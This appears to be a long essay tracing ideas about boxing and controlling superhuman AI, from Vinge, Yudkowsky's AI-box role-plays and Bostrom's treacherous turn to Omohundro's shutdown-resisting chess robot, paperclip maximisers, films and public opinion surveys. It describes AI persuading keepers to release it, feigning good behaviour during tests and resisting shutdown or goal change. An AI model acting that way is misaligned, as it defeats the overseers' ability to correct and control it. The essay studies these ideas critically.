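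The rest of the novel depends on a confinement that works. Vinge divides the galaxy into Zones, and in most of them the laws of nature limit how clever a machine can become. He described the Zones to Blaschke as a gimmick that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". He needed to hold superhuman minds back in his fiction because he liked writing about interstellar empires and believed that by the time any existed, humans would no longer be in charge.

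Vinge's 1993 paper generalises from this difficulty. Perhaps, he writes, science fiction writers "felt the first concrete impact" of the coming change, because they had to tell specific stories about what technology would do and increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future". It is doubtful that science fiction writers had the idea first. Vinge cites four works to show recognition spreading after 1960, of which three are fiction and two are his own. I. J. Good had published his first version of the intelligence explosion in 1959. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a Reason interview from about 2007, Vinge said he did not find Good's 1965 paper until probably the 1990s. He named the novelists Olaf Stapledon and Poul Anderson and the editor John W. Campbell among the storytellers who had pointed him in that direction.

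Vinge's claim is more convincing as a description of the novelist's job. A novelist has to describe what people do after the human era ends, while a forecaster can simply predict that it will end.

The stories matter less to the argument itself. The NASA version mentions Asimov's Laws and cites Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* for a law against machines that imitate the human mind. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, omits both references but keeps both of Vinge's arguments against confinement, which are no weaker for it. Vinge made only a modest claim for fiction as evidence. He told the magazine *Reason* that it might do for humanity what dreaming does for a sleeper, since most dreams are nonsense but occasionally people wake up and realise that they have underestimated a threat.

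### The AI-box role-plays

People could test only one part of Vinge's argument themselves: whether a keeper would give in to a persuasive message. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, did so in 2002 after people told him that they would just refuse to release a machine. He played an AI in a box, a doubter played its gatekeeper, and they talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to open the box for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer the gatekeeper real money or any other reward outside the game.

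The first two gatekeepers both let Yudkowsky out. In his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he wrote that he later played three more games for money, won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he began to lose. That makes three releases in five games. Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?*, an excerpt from a 2019 article, gives the same total, relying on his account.

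Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts, and his rules let the players keep them private, so outsiders cannot tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds. He may have found a good argument for releasing an AI, or he may have persuaded them that a surprising result would make people take the danger seriously, which would be a reason to open a pretend box but not a real one.

The games refute the claim that nobody could talk a confident person into opening the box, since a single release is enough to disprove it, but they are of little use for estimating how often it would happen. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They were far from a random sample, since they cared enough about the question to spend an evening on it.

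The games were also not much like guarding a real machine. A real guard could have colleagues, written orders and permission to walk away, and would know that a mistake might be a disaster, whereas releasing Yudkowsky hurt nobody. The games may therefore overstate the risk of release. But they may also understate it, because the gatekeepers faced only a human being who thought at their own speed. The results don't show which effect is larger. The two refusals deserve as much attention as the three releases, because they show that an ordinary person could hold out against someone who had already won earlier games.

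### Chalmers and Bostrom

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, discussed confinement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In a "leakproof" singularity, people create intelligent machines inside a simulated world and let nothing out. They could study the machines there and decide later whether to give them access to the real world.

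Chalmers argues that a perfectly sealed simulated world would be useless, because no one could look into it. Anyone who does look learns something that affects what they do, so information has already leaked out. He therefore also considers what information gets in. A machine that knows nothing about human beings will find it harder to influence them, so he recommends that, at least at first, people watch it without talking to it or telling it about themselves. Even then, a very clever machine might work out something about its makers from the design of its world.

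This turns the objection about scarce data into a policy. Vinge's keepers could weaken the machine by withholding information from it. That would also make it less useful, though the loss would be smaller for some tasks than for others. A machine that knew nothing about people could still prove theorems, but it could hardly advise a hospital.

By this time other philosophers and computer scientists were publishing papers on confinement methods, many of them about the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the discussion to a wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what a machine can do, as distinct from shaping its goals. Walls can limit its physical effects and narrow channels can limit its messages, but anyone who reads the messages is part of the barrier, and Bostrom doubts that people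 are secure enough for that role.

Bostrom also argues against using confinement as a test. Suppose engineers keep a machine in a box, watch it behave well for a year and then release it. An unfriendly machine that understood the arrangement would behave as well as a friendly one, because good behaviour would get it released. Bostrom calls its later change of conduct the "treacherous turn". The lost robot in Asimov's 1947 story used a similar trick when it copied the innocent robots around it.

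An example with invented figures shows how little engineers might learn from such a test. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that their machine is unfriendly. A friendly machine passes 99 times in 100, and an unfriendly one that knows about the test always passes. After a pass, the chance that the machine is unfriendly is very slightly higher, but still about 10 per cent. This result depends on the unfriendly machine both knowing about the test and being good at pretending. If it passed only half the time, a pass would cut the chance to about 5 per cent, so tests are most informative while machines are still bad at pretending.

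Bostrom thought boxes were worth having as an extra precaution during development, the stage at which AI systems escaped from test environments in 2026. But he regarded limits on what a machine can do as temporary at best. He argued that unless people meant to confine the machine forever, they would eventually have to give it goals that made it safe to let out.

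## 1996 to 2014: researchers replace the hostile machine with the indifferent one

Nick Bostrom concluded in 2014 that if people could not keep a superhuman machine in a box forever, they would eventually have to rely on its goals. He and other futurists had been arguing about the goals of machines since the 1990s. They kept the outcome of the old stories, in which machines displace or destroy people, but changed the cause from hatred or fear to a goal that people happened to be in the way of.

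### The mailing lists

Much of this argument developed on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Most of its members were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and many read science fiction. According to lukeprog, hundreds of discussions there produced ideas that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later published. Subscribers agreed to keep the early messages private, and the public archive starts in 1996, so outsiders cannot check who had which idea first.

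For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence. They included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, as well as I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler. Thirteen sent comments, but Good, Minsky and Drexler did not. Vinge replied, and the discussion then moved to the mailing list for two weeks.

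Bostrom had already made half of the new argument in his comment, where he called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose some worthier goal. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into park benches, and his only difficulty was imagining why anybody would build one.

Yudkowsky at first believed nearly the opposite, and in a message to another list he later admitted to having been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences (Yudkowsky, 2004). By October 2000 he was already a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and was arguing that people would have to design AI to be friendly. The novelist Damien Broderick suggested that most AI researchers would find this premature, like fitting a horse-drawn buggy with a windshield for breaking the sound barrier.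 Yudkowsky (2000) answered, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy...", implying that the precaution was less premature for a machine that could improve itself.

Within fifteen years, people who had argued by email as a hobby had positions at research institutes. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen commenters, worked there. The title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) lists Hanson as a research associate of Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky as a research fellow at MIRI, which published the book.

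### Any goal with any intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its standard form. Its *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be superb at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, as its only final goal.

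He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

Bostrom defends his thesis against the common objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people is wrong. He cites the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly without ever acquiring such beliefs.

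Bostrom also discusses a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but points out that the man could still be very good at planning to satisfy it. Someone guarding against a machine needs to know what it can do, and it matters little whether a philosopher would call the machine rational.

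*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) notes that Bostrom's answer to his critics relies on final goals that are both overwhelming and stable. Few human goals are overwhelming or stable. Bostrom needs only the possibility of a machine with such goals, which makes his thesis easy to defend, but the thesis doesn't show that anyone is likely to build a machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand. To support that, he argues separately that a machine with one simple goal is probably easier to build than one with human values. This looks less certain now than in 2012, because companies pretrain language models on human writing before they train them to pursue particular goals.

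### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine whose only goal is to count sand might do harm. An earlier speaker, who had talked about military robots, had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro replies that chess robots could do harm too.

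Suppose a robot's only goal is to play chess. It plays twenty games a day and would otherwise run for ten more years, or about 73,000 games, but its owner is about to switch it off for good. If it does nothing, it will play no more games. If it tries to stop him and has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, it will play 730 more games on average. The robot therefore has a reason to resist even though it doesn't fear death, unlike HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, who fought disconnection only after he panicked.

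The same calculation applies to a machine that counts sand or cures diseases. Omohundro argued that almost any powerful goal-seeking machine would also try to improve itself, gather resources and protect its goal from change. His example of goal protection is a machine that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goal to burning them, its future actions would destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to resist the change.

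*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom, who calls the idea *instrumental convergence*, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because not filing would interfere with their other goals.

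*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of chess positions it searches. This is true of every ordinary chess program. It can't resist its owner because it represents only chess positions, not its owner or its off switch. But Omohundro was describing systems that predict the effects of their actions in the world, so the objection limits his argument to such systems without refuting it. The computer scientist Amnon Eden limits the argument further in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), noting that Omohundro assumes machines that improve themselves and maximise a numerical measure of success, under pressures such as free markets.

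Bostrom accepts that the shared subgoals have drawbacks and that a machine will not always pursue them. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. A machine with reliable advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence, and one with strong rivals might gain too little from seizing resources to justify the conflict.

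Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may not limit what a machine does. His example is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, but it may have miscounted. Suppose it starts with a one per cent chance that it miscounted, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth. After five checks the chance is one in ten million, which is still more than zero. If the machine has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it will go on checking and may gather resources to check more thoroughly. The argument depends on both conditions. A machine that placed even a small value on leaving things alone would soon stop, and so would one whose goal was to be 99.9 per cent sure.

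Bostrom argues that self-interest might lead machines to cooperate with people only for a time. A machine that behaved well because it needed people would have no reason to continue once it could do without them.

### Paperclips and bottles

The paperclip example combines the two theses. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, supposes that well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

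People would never need as many paperclips as the earth could supply. A paperclip weighs about a gram and roughly a third of the earth's mass is iron, so the planet contains enough for about 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips, which would last two million billion years if people bought a trillion a year. The company's managers would want the machine to stop almost at once, and a machine that understood them would foresee this. It would therefore have a reason to keep them from interfering long before it needed their factory, steel or the iron in their blood.

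Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell, has the same kind of badly stated goal as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Bostrom ends with a version of the moral Wiener drew from "The Monkey's Paw", that people should be careful what they wish for. But the factory doesn't take its owner into account. It makes the same number of bottles each day with the machinery it was given, and he can switch it off when he finally visits the warehouse. The owner loses control because he finds out too late, so a weekly stock check would save the factory. In Bostrom's example, the managers may find out in time and still fail, because the machine has planned for their intervention and would treat a stock check as another obstacle.

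An article in Scientific American combines the two arguments by quoting Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine and then describing a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee.

*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival, attributes the danger to a powerful agent "that lacks common sense". This is misleading, and it invites the reply that a machine that misunderstands its orders would be too stupid to conquer the world. The paperclip machine might understand that nobody wanted what it was doing. Its goal is to make paperclips, so it would use what people want only to predict what they will do next.

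Bostrom and Yudkowsky both have some claim to the paperclip example. GreaterWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* says Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the Extropians list. He did so in March 2003, about five months before Bostrom presented his paper, but Bostrom had probably written the paper earlier, and he had published his park-bench example in 1998. Minsky had a similar example, in which a machine consumes the earth to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

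The two men also meant different things by it. In Bostrom's paper, the programmers give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a case where people try to give a machine one goal and it develops another, which looks arbitrary to them. More careful instructions would help in Bostrom's case but not in Yudkowsky's. Bostrom had earlier wondered why anybody would build a machine whose only goal was park benches, and Yudkowsky's case offers an answer, since people could build one without choosing that goal.

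In his 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

### Asimov's laws as a safety plan

People who heard such arguments often asked why engineers couldn't just install Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. When the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004, the Singularity Institute set up a website called *3 Laws Unsafe*. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that Asimov probably wrote the laws to fail in interesting ways and give him plots.

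The wording of the laws is part of the problem, because an engineer would have to define "harm" and "human being" exactly and specify how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to a few. The strict ranking of the laws is also a problem, because the duty to prevent harm comes before any order. Someone is always in danger somewhere, so a capable robot that took the First Law literally would never carry out ordinary orders.

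Omohundro's talk makes a more general criticism, without mentioning Asimov. He considers giving a machine a kind of revulsion at changing itself, and concludes that a machine with a strong enough reason to change would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, and might build a second machine that lacked it. Rules that hold a mind back from what it wants fail if it finds a single case they don't cover. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, therefore tried to design a machine whose goals would make it benevolent and which would not want to get around them.

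This objection works better against adding the laws to some other machine than against Asimov's own robots, most of which have no goals that conflict with the laws. Eden is also kinder to Asimov, crediting him with taking it for granted that a thinking machine needs safeguards, as any tool does. The researchers agreed with Asimov on that point.

### Film plots and hypotheses

The same writers complained that journalists illustrated their work with pictures from *The Terminator*. Eden, who co-edited a 2013 collection of essays for and against the singularity, thought the pictures had damaged the debate. He distinguished what he called the singularity "meme", in which malevolent robots rise up and hunt people down, from the hypotheses that researchers defend. He said that nearly all of those researchers reject the idea of a robot uprising, but that critics keep refuting the film's plot as if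 the researchers had proposed it.

Eden argues that hostility requires an extra assumption, that human emotions such as malice would appear in a machine without anyone putting them there. Indifference doesn't require this assumption, and it can still cause harm. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they build motorways over anthills without having anything against ants. These comparisons don't show that a machine would have large projects of its own, which the arguments about goals try to establish.

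Bostrom illustrates the same error by quoting Yudkowsky on old pulp magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky says the artist never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. People who imagine an angry machine likewise give it their own feelings without noticing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks even "psychopath" is the wrong word for a paperclip maximiser, since human norms never applied to it. Omohundro was less careful and compared his chess robot to a "human sociopath".

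The distinction between plot and hypothesis is less clear than Eden suggests. In the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks because its operators are trying to shut it down, and a chess robot would have the same reason. Eden exempts *2001* and *Ex Machina*, whose machines he finds more rational, so his complaint is about some films and how people use them.

Publicity for the researchers' work used the films too. Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a press release for a later paper by Omohundro, compares his argument to the plot of a *Terminator* film. His publisher also produced a comic strip about a chess robot to go with *Terminator Genisys*, and Omohundro (2015) posted it on his website. A reader there told him about Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", a story more than a century old in which a chess-playing machine kills its inventor during a game. Omohundro replied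 that he hadn't seen it. If his memory is right, he and Bierce came up with the murderous chess robot separately, though such an odd detail would normally suggest borrowing.

### A story about people in a box

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against treating stories as evidence, but he wrote fiction about AI before and after that. In 2003 he posted a "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table" for a role-playing game. Players who botch the design of an AI roll three ten-sided dice to find out what goes wrong.

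"That Alien Message" (2008), a more ambitious story, is set in a world where geniuses are far more common than in ours. One night the stars begin to flash in a pattern, and more flashes follow at intervals of years. Scientists work out that the flashes are pictures from another universe and that their own is a simulation on somebody's computer. The people outside think much more slowly and are not very bright. Over many generations, which take only a short time outside, the people inside learn the outer universe's physics and trick their makers into giving them a way to act there.

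The story reverses the usual point of view by placing the reader in the box with the clever captives, whose guards notice nothing. It also answers the objection that thinking time cannot replace facts. Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently intelligent machine could think of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, after seeing three film frames of a falling apple.

A superintelligence that watched a film of a falling apple might think of general relativity, but it could not learn from the film whether the theory was true. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, which no ordinary camera could detect. In "That Alien Message", the captives' guesses turn out right because Yudkowsky decided they would. The captives, who stand in for an AI, are also human and don't want to be at somebody else's mercy. This makes their escape easy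 to believe, as it did with Vinge's locked house, but it repeats the mistake Yudkowsky had found on the magazine covers, which was to give nonhuman minds human desires.

### Whether fiction already had indifferent machines

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is the best test of how new the indifferent machine was, because its humanoids, which smother people with care, do most of what Bostrom's machine does. They bear no grudge, cannot be talked out of their directive, and spread from planet to planet because there are always more people to protect. lukeprog's timeline cites the story as an early case of what Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the words of its goal in a way its makers would hate.

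The humanoids differ from the paperclip machine in two ways. They resist correction because their inventor protected their central brain from tampering, while a paperclip machine would work out for itself that it should resist. Their goal is also about people, however badly it turns out, so they would never take a person apart for the iron in his body.

Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) comes closer on the first point. lukeprog notes that its program develops the subgoals of preserving itself and acquiring resources, and fakes its death to grow in secret.

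Decades before Omohundro's talk, novelists had described both a disastrous goal without malice and the subgoals that might follow from one. There is no sign that Bostrom took the idea from them. His 2003 paper cites Vinge's essay and Drexler's book but no fiction. But a novelist could not show that the behaviour is general. Williamson's story is about one directive, so a reader could conclude that the inventor should have picked a better one. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a great many other directives would lead to the same behaviour, including some that seem harmless, such as playing chess.

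## 2014 to 2025: films, open letters and public opinion

In 2014, the year Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a newspaper article about uncontrollable machines. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind continues inside a computer. In the article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

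The article also uses the film to explain the idea of machines that keep improving their own design. In one sentence it credits I. J. Good with realising that this could happen, and gives both Vernor Vinge's name for the result, "singularity", and the name that Depp's character uses. It adds that events might unfold differently from the film. It argues that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a brain does. This supports the claim that such machines are possible, but doesn't show when they might arrive or whether people could control them.

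The article then compares AI to a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly answer, "OK, call us when you get here", yet the article says this is roughly how the world was treating AI. The comparison assumes that something powerful with its own purposes is coming, which is the point in dispute. It works better as a complaint about the lack of research, which the article says only a few non-profit institutes were doing seriously, naming four. Moss (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all advised one of these, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tegmark had helped to found another, the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article mention neither connection.

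### Ex Machina and its adviser

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* opened in Britain in January 2015. A programmer called Caleb visits a remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, is conscious. Her maker keeps her behind glass and locked doors. She wins Caleb's sympathy, he arranges for the doors to open, and she leaves him locked inside. Vinge and Bostrom had both worried that the person who talks to the machine would be the weakest part of the barrier.

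The film's scientific adviser was Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Garland said that Shanahan's book on consciousness, *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, had "crystallised his thinking", according to Imperial College London's *DoC Academic advises top film director for "Ex Machina"Sci-Fi film*. Shanahan told Holmes, in *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan*, that Garland had said much the same in a 2013 email to him. Garland confirmed to Scientific American that he had sent Shanahan the script to vet. Shanahan told Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that he thought his main influence came through the book, before there was a script, and that he prompted only "a few tiny changes" afterwards.

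The two men's accounts agree, and the film contains a hidden reference to the book, so this is one of the best-documented cases of a scientist influencing a film about AI. But the book is about consciousness, so the evidence connects Shanahan with the question of whether Ava has a mind, not with her escape. Similarly, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Good and Marvin Minsky had a documented influence on how HAL came to think but not on why he killed. When Smith asked Shanahan what AI film he would make, he suggested something like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people and machines live in harmony.

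### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the letter cites twelve works of research and nonfiction, including *Superintelligence* and books by Russell and Tegmark. It mentions no films or novels. Russell and Tegmark both signed it, as did Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a chess robot would resist being switched off. George Dyson also signed. His book *Darwin Among the Machines* has the same title as Samuel Butler's letter of 1863.

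The question about losing control is ambiguous. It follows questions about propaganda, jobs and nonhuman minds that might "replace us", and comes just before a statement that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. A signatory could have feared losing control to machines, to a few companies, or to both, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people expected machines to take over.

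*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes the events that followed the letter. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco soon issued a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter, became chair of a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. The center also helped to draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, but the governor vetoed it.

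Von der Leyen's warning almost certainly came from the statement, because it repeats the statement's wording. Films may have prepared her audience to take the warning seriously or to laugh at it, but they are not needed to explain how it reached her.

### Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, reported for the Associated Press that Biden and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to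 worry about".

Other outlets gave the film more credit for the order. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who teaches about popular culture and policy, collected similar headlines, including one from the AV Club that Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, he found that none of these stories added information about the order beyond the original report, and called the film's role "modest at best".

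The dates support Drezner. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings with scientists, executives and campaigners. At one in San Francisco in June, a month before the film opened in American cinemas, Biden told his visitors, "This is important. Take as long as you need." Boak and O'Brien trace one part of the order, the priority given to labelling what AI produces, to the possibility of fakes. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard about software that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

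The connection is weaker than the one between Ronald Reagan and *WarGames*, because Reagan asked for someone to look into that film's plot, and Boak and O'Brien do not mention Biden making a similar request.

### Which stories people recognise

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held four workshops on how people portray AI, with more than 150 experts. One speaker had analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* attributes such repetition to commercial motives, since conflict holds an audience and studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes. Editors in a hurry choose pictures that readers already know, so the Terminator became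 the usual illustration for British articles about AI safety.

The workshops also discussed exaggerated hopes for AI. The write-up's example of "grand hopes" is the 2014 article's suggestion that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. The organisers' remedy, set out in the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), was more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". More variety might equally reduce confidence if the new stories were about real failures.

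In 2019 Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, published a survey of 1,078 people chosen to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI, 85 per cent, judged eight short descriptions of what it might do, four hopeful and four fearful. They marked each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted marks of 1 to 3 as concern. The four fears came out as follows:

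| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and social life | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Please people so well that they prefer its company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Just as many people worried about preferring the company of AI as about being replaced, although far fewer had heard of the first idea. Many of them seem to have found it disturbing as soon as they read it. This suggests that people don't fear AI mainly because they have heard frightening stories about it, since the best-known stories would then worry them most.

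The researchers call the second fear in the table "Uprising", but the description people read said only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Somebody who agreed might have been thinking of Skynet, of an indifferent machine, or of a society that had gradually handed its decisions to computers.

Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. A quarter mentioned robots, possibly because of films they had seen. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are out of date as a measure of British opinion.

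### What a correlation cannot show

Some studies find that people who watch more science fiction are more positive about robots or AI, the opposite of what we would expect if films made people afraid of AI. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary results in which people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI programs that generate images.

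These results don't show that the films reassured anyone, since people who already like technology may choose to watch them. Other factors, such as gender, may also affect both viewing and opinion. In the British survey, 48 per cent of men had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, compared with 39 per cent of women, and in American surveys men are more favourable to AI. People who know such stories could therefore like AI better even if the stories had never changed anybody's mind.

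An experiment avoids this problem by deciding at random who sees what. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran one with 1,936 American adults in March 2020 (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others read both statements or neither. The researchers separately assigned each person to see pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing film machines (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films), or no pictures at all. People then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which gave a score from 0 (opposed) to 4 (in favour).

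The pictures had no significant effect by themselves but had a slight effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines and read the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw virtual assistants and read the hopeful sentence. This gap of about half a point is between the two extremes of sixteen groups of roughly 120 people each, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate a difference. The combination of text and picture accounted for about one per cent of the variation in people's answers.

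Psychologists showed volunteers a whole film with a humanoid robot in a main role, a better test of film's influence than a glance at a still picture. The film gave them a clearer idea of such robots, which was associated with more willingness to use one. The result still held two weeks later. Films can evidently influence opinion, though not always towards fear.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and Good Authority, a political science site, notes that the media have taken up the theme. The political scientist Charli Carpenter compared people's reactions to a campaign against "killer robots" and one against "fully autonomous weapons", and found that the name made no difference to their support. She concluded that the campaigners were drawing on an existing fear rather than creating one.

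In both experiments, though, nearly every adult in the comparison groups had grown up with *The Terminator* or with jokes about it, so the researchers could measure only the effect of one more reminder. One would expect a small effect if films had no influence, but also if they had shaped attitudes decades earlier. Research is also scarce, and a review by Ma'rof (2024) of how negative stereotypes in science fiction and fantasy affect attitudes to AI covered only nine studies.

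### What people can imagine

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

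Participants imagined bad futures easily and often drew them from films. One student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were shorter and duller, mostly robots that did the washing-up. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves.

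Few of the students expected the films to come true. Most thought the stories contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they tended to place the worst outcomes a hundred or two hundred years away. A few liked AI better because they found the films unfairly negative. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots.

These interviews suggest why the British survey and the American experiment found so little evidence of films' influence. People can use *The Terminator* to describe a disaster without expecting one, and a question about what is likely would not detect that use. However, the study has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same students would have imagined without the films. Disasters may also be easier to describe than contentment.

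### Japan

The best comparison would be with people who grew up on different stories. The Royal Society points to Japan, where fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools. The best-known figure there is Doraemon, a blue robot cat. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that began in 1952, is a friendly robot child. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a giant robot that obeys whoever holds its remote control, so any danger in its stories comes from that person.

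Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much happier than the British with the idea of an AI friend. In their own survey, 30 per cent were concerned about a "perfect friend" and only 11 per cent were excited. This suggests that at least one fear about AI varies between countries, but someone could welcome a robot friend and still worry about a computer in charge of the power grid. Japan and Britain also differ in many ways besides their stories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stories.

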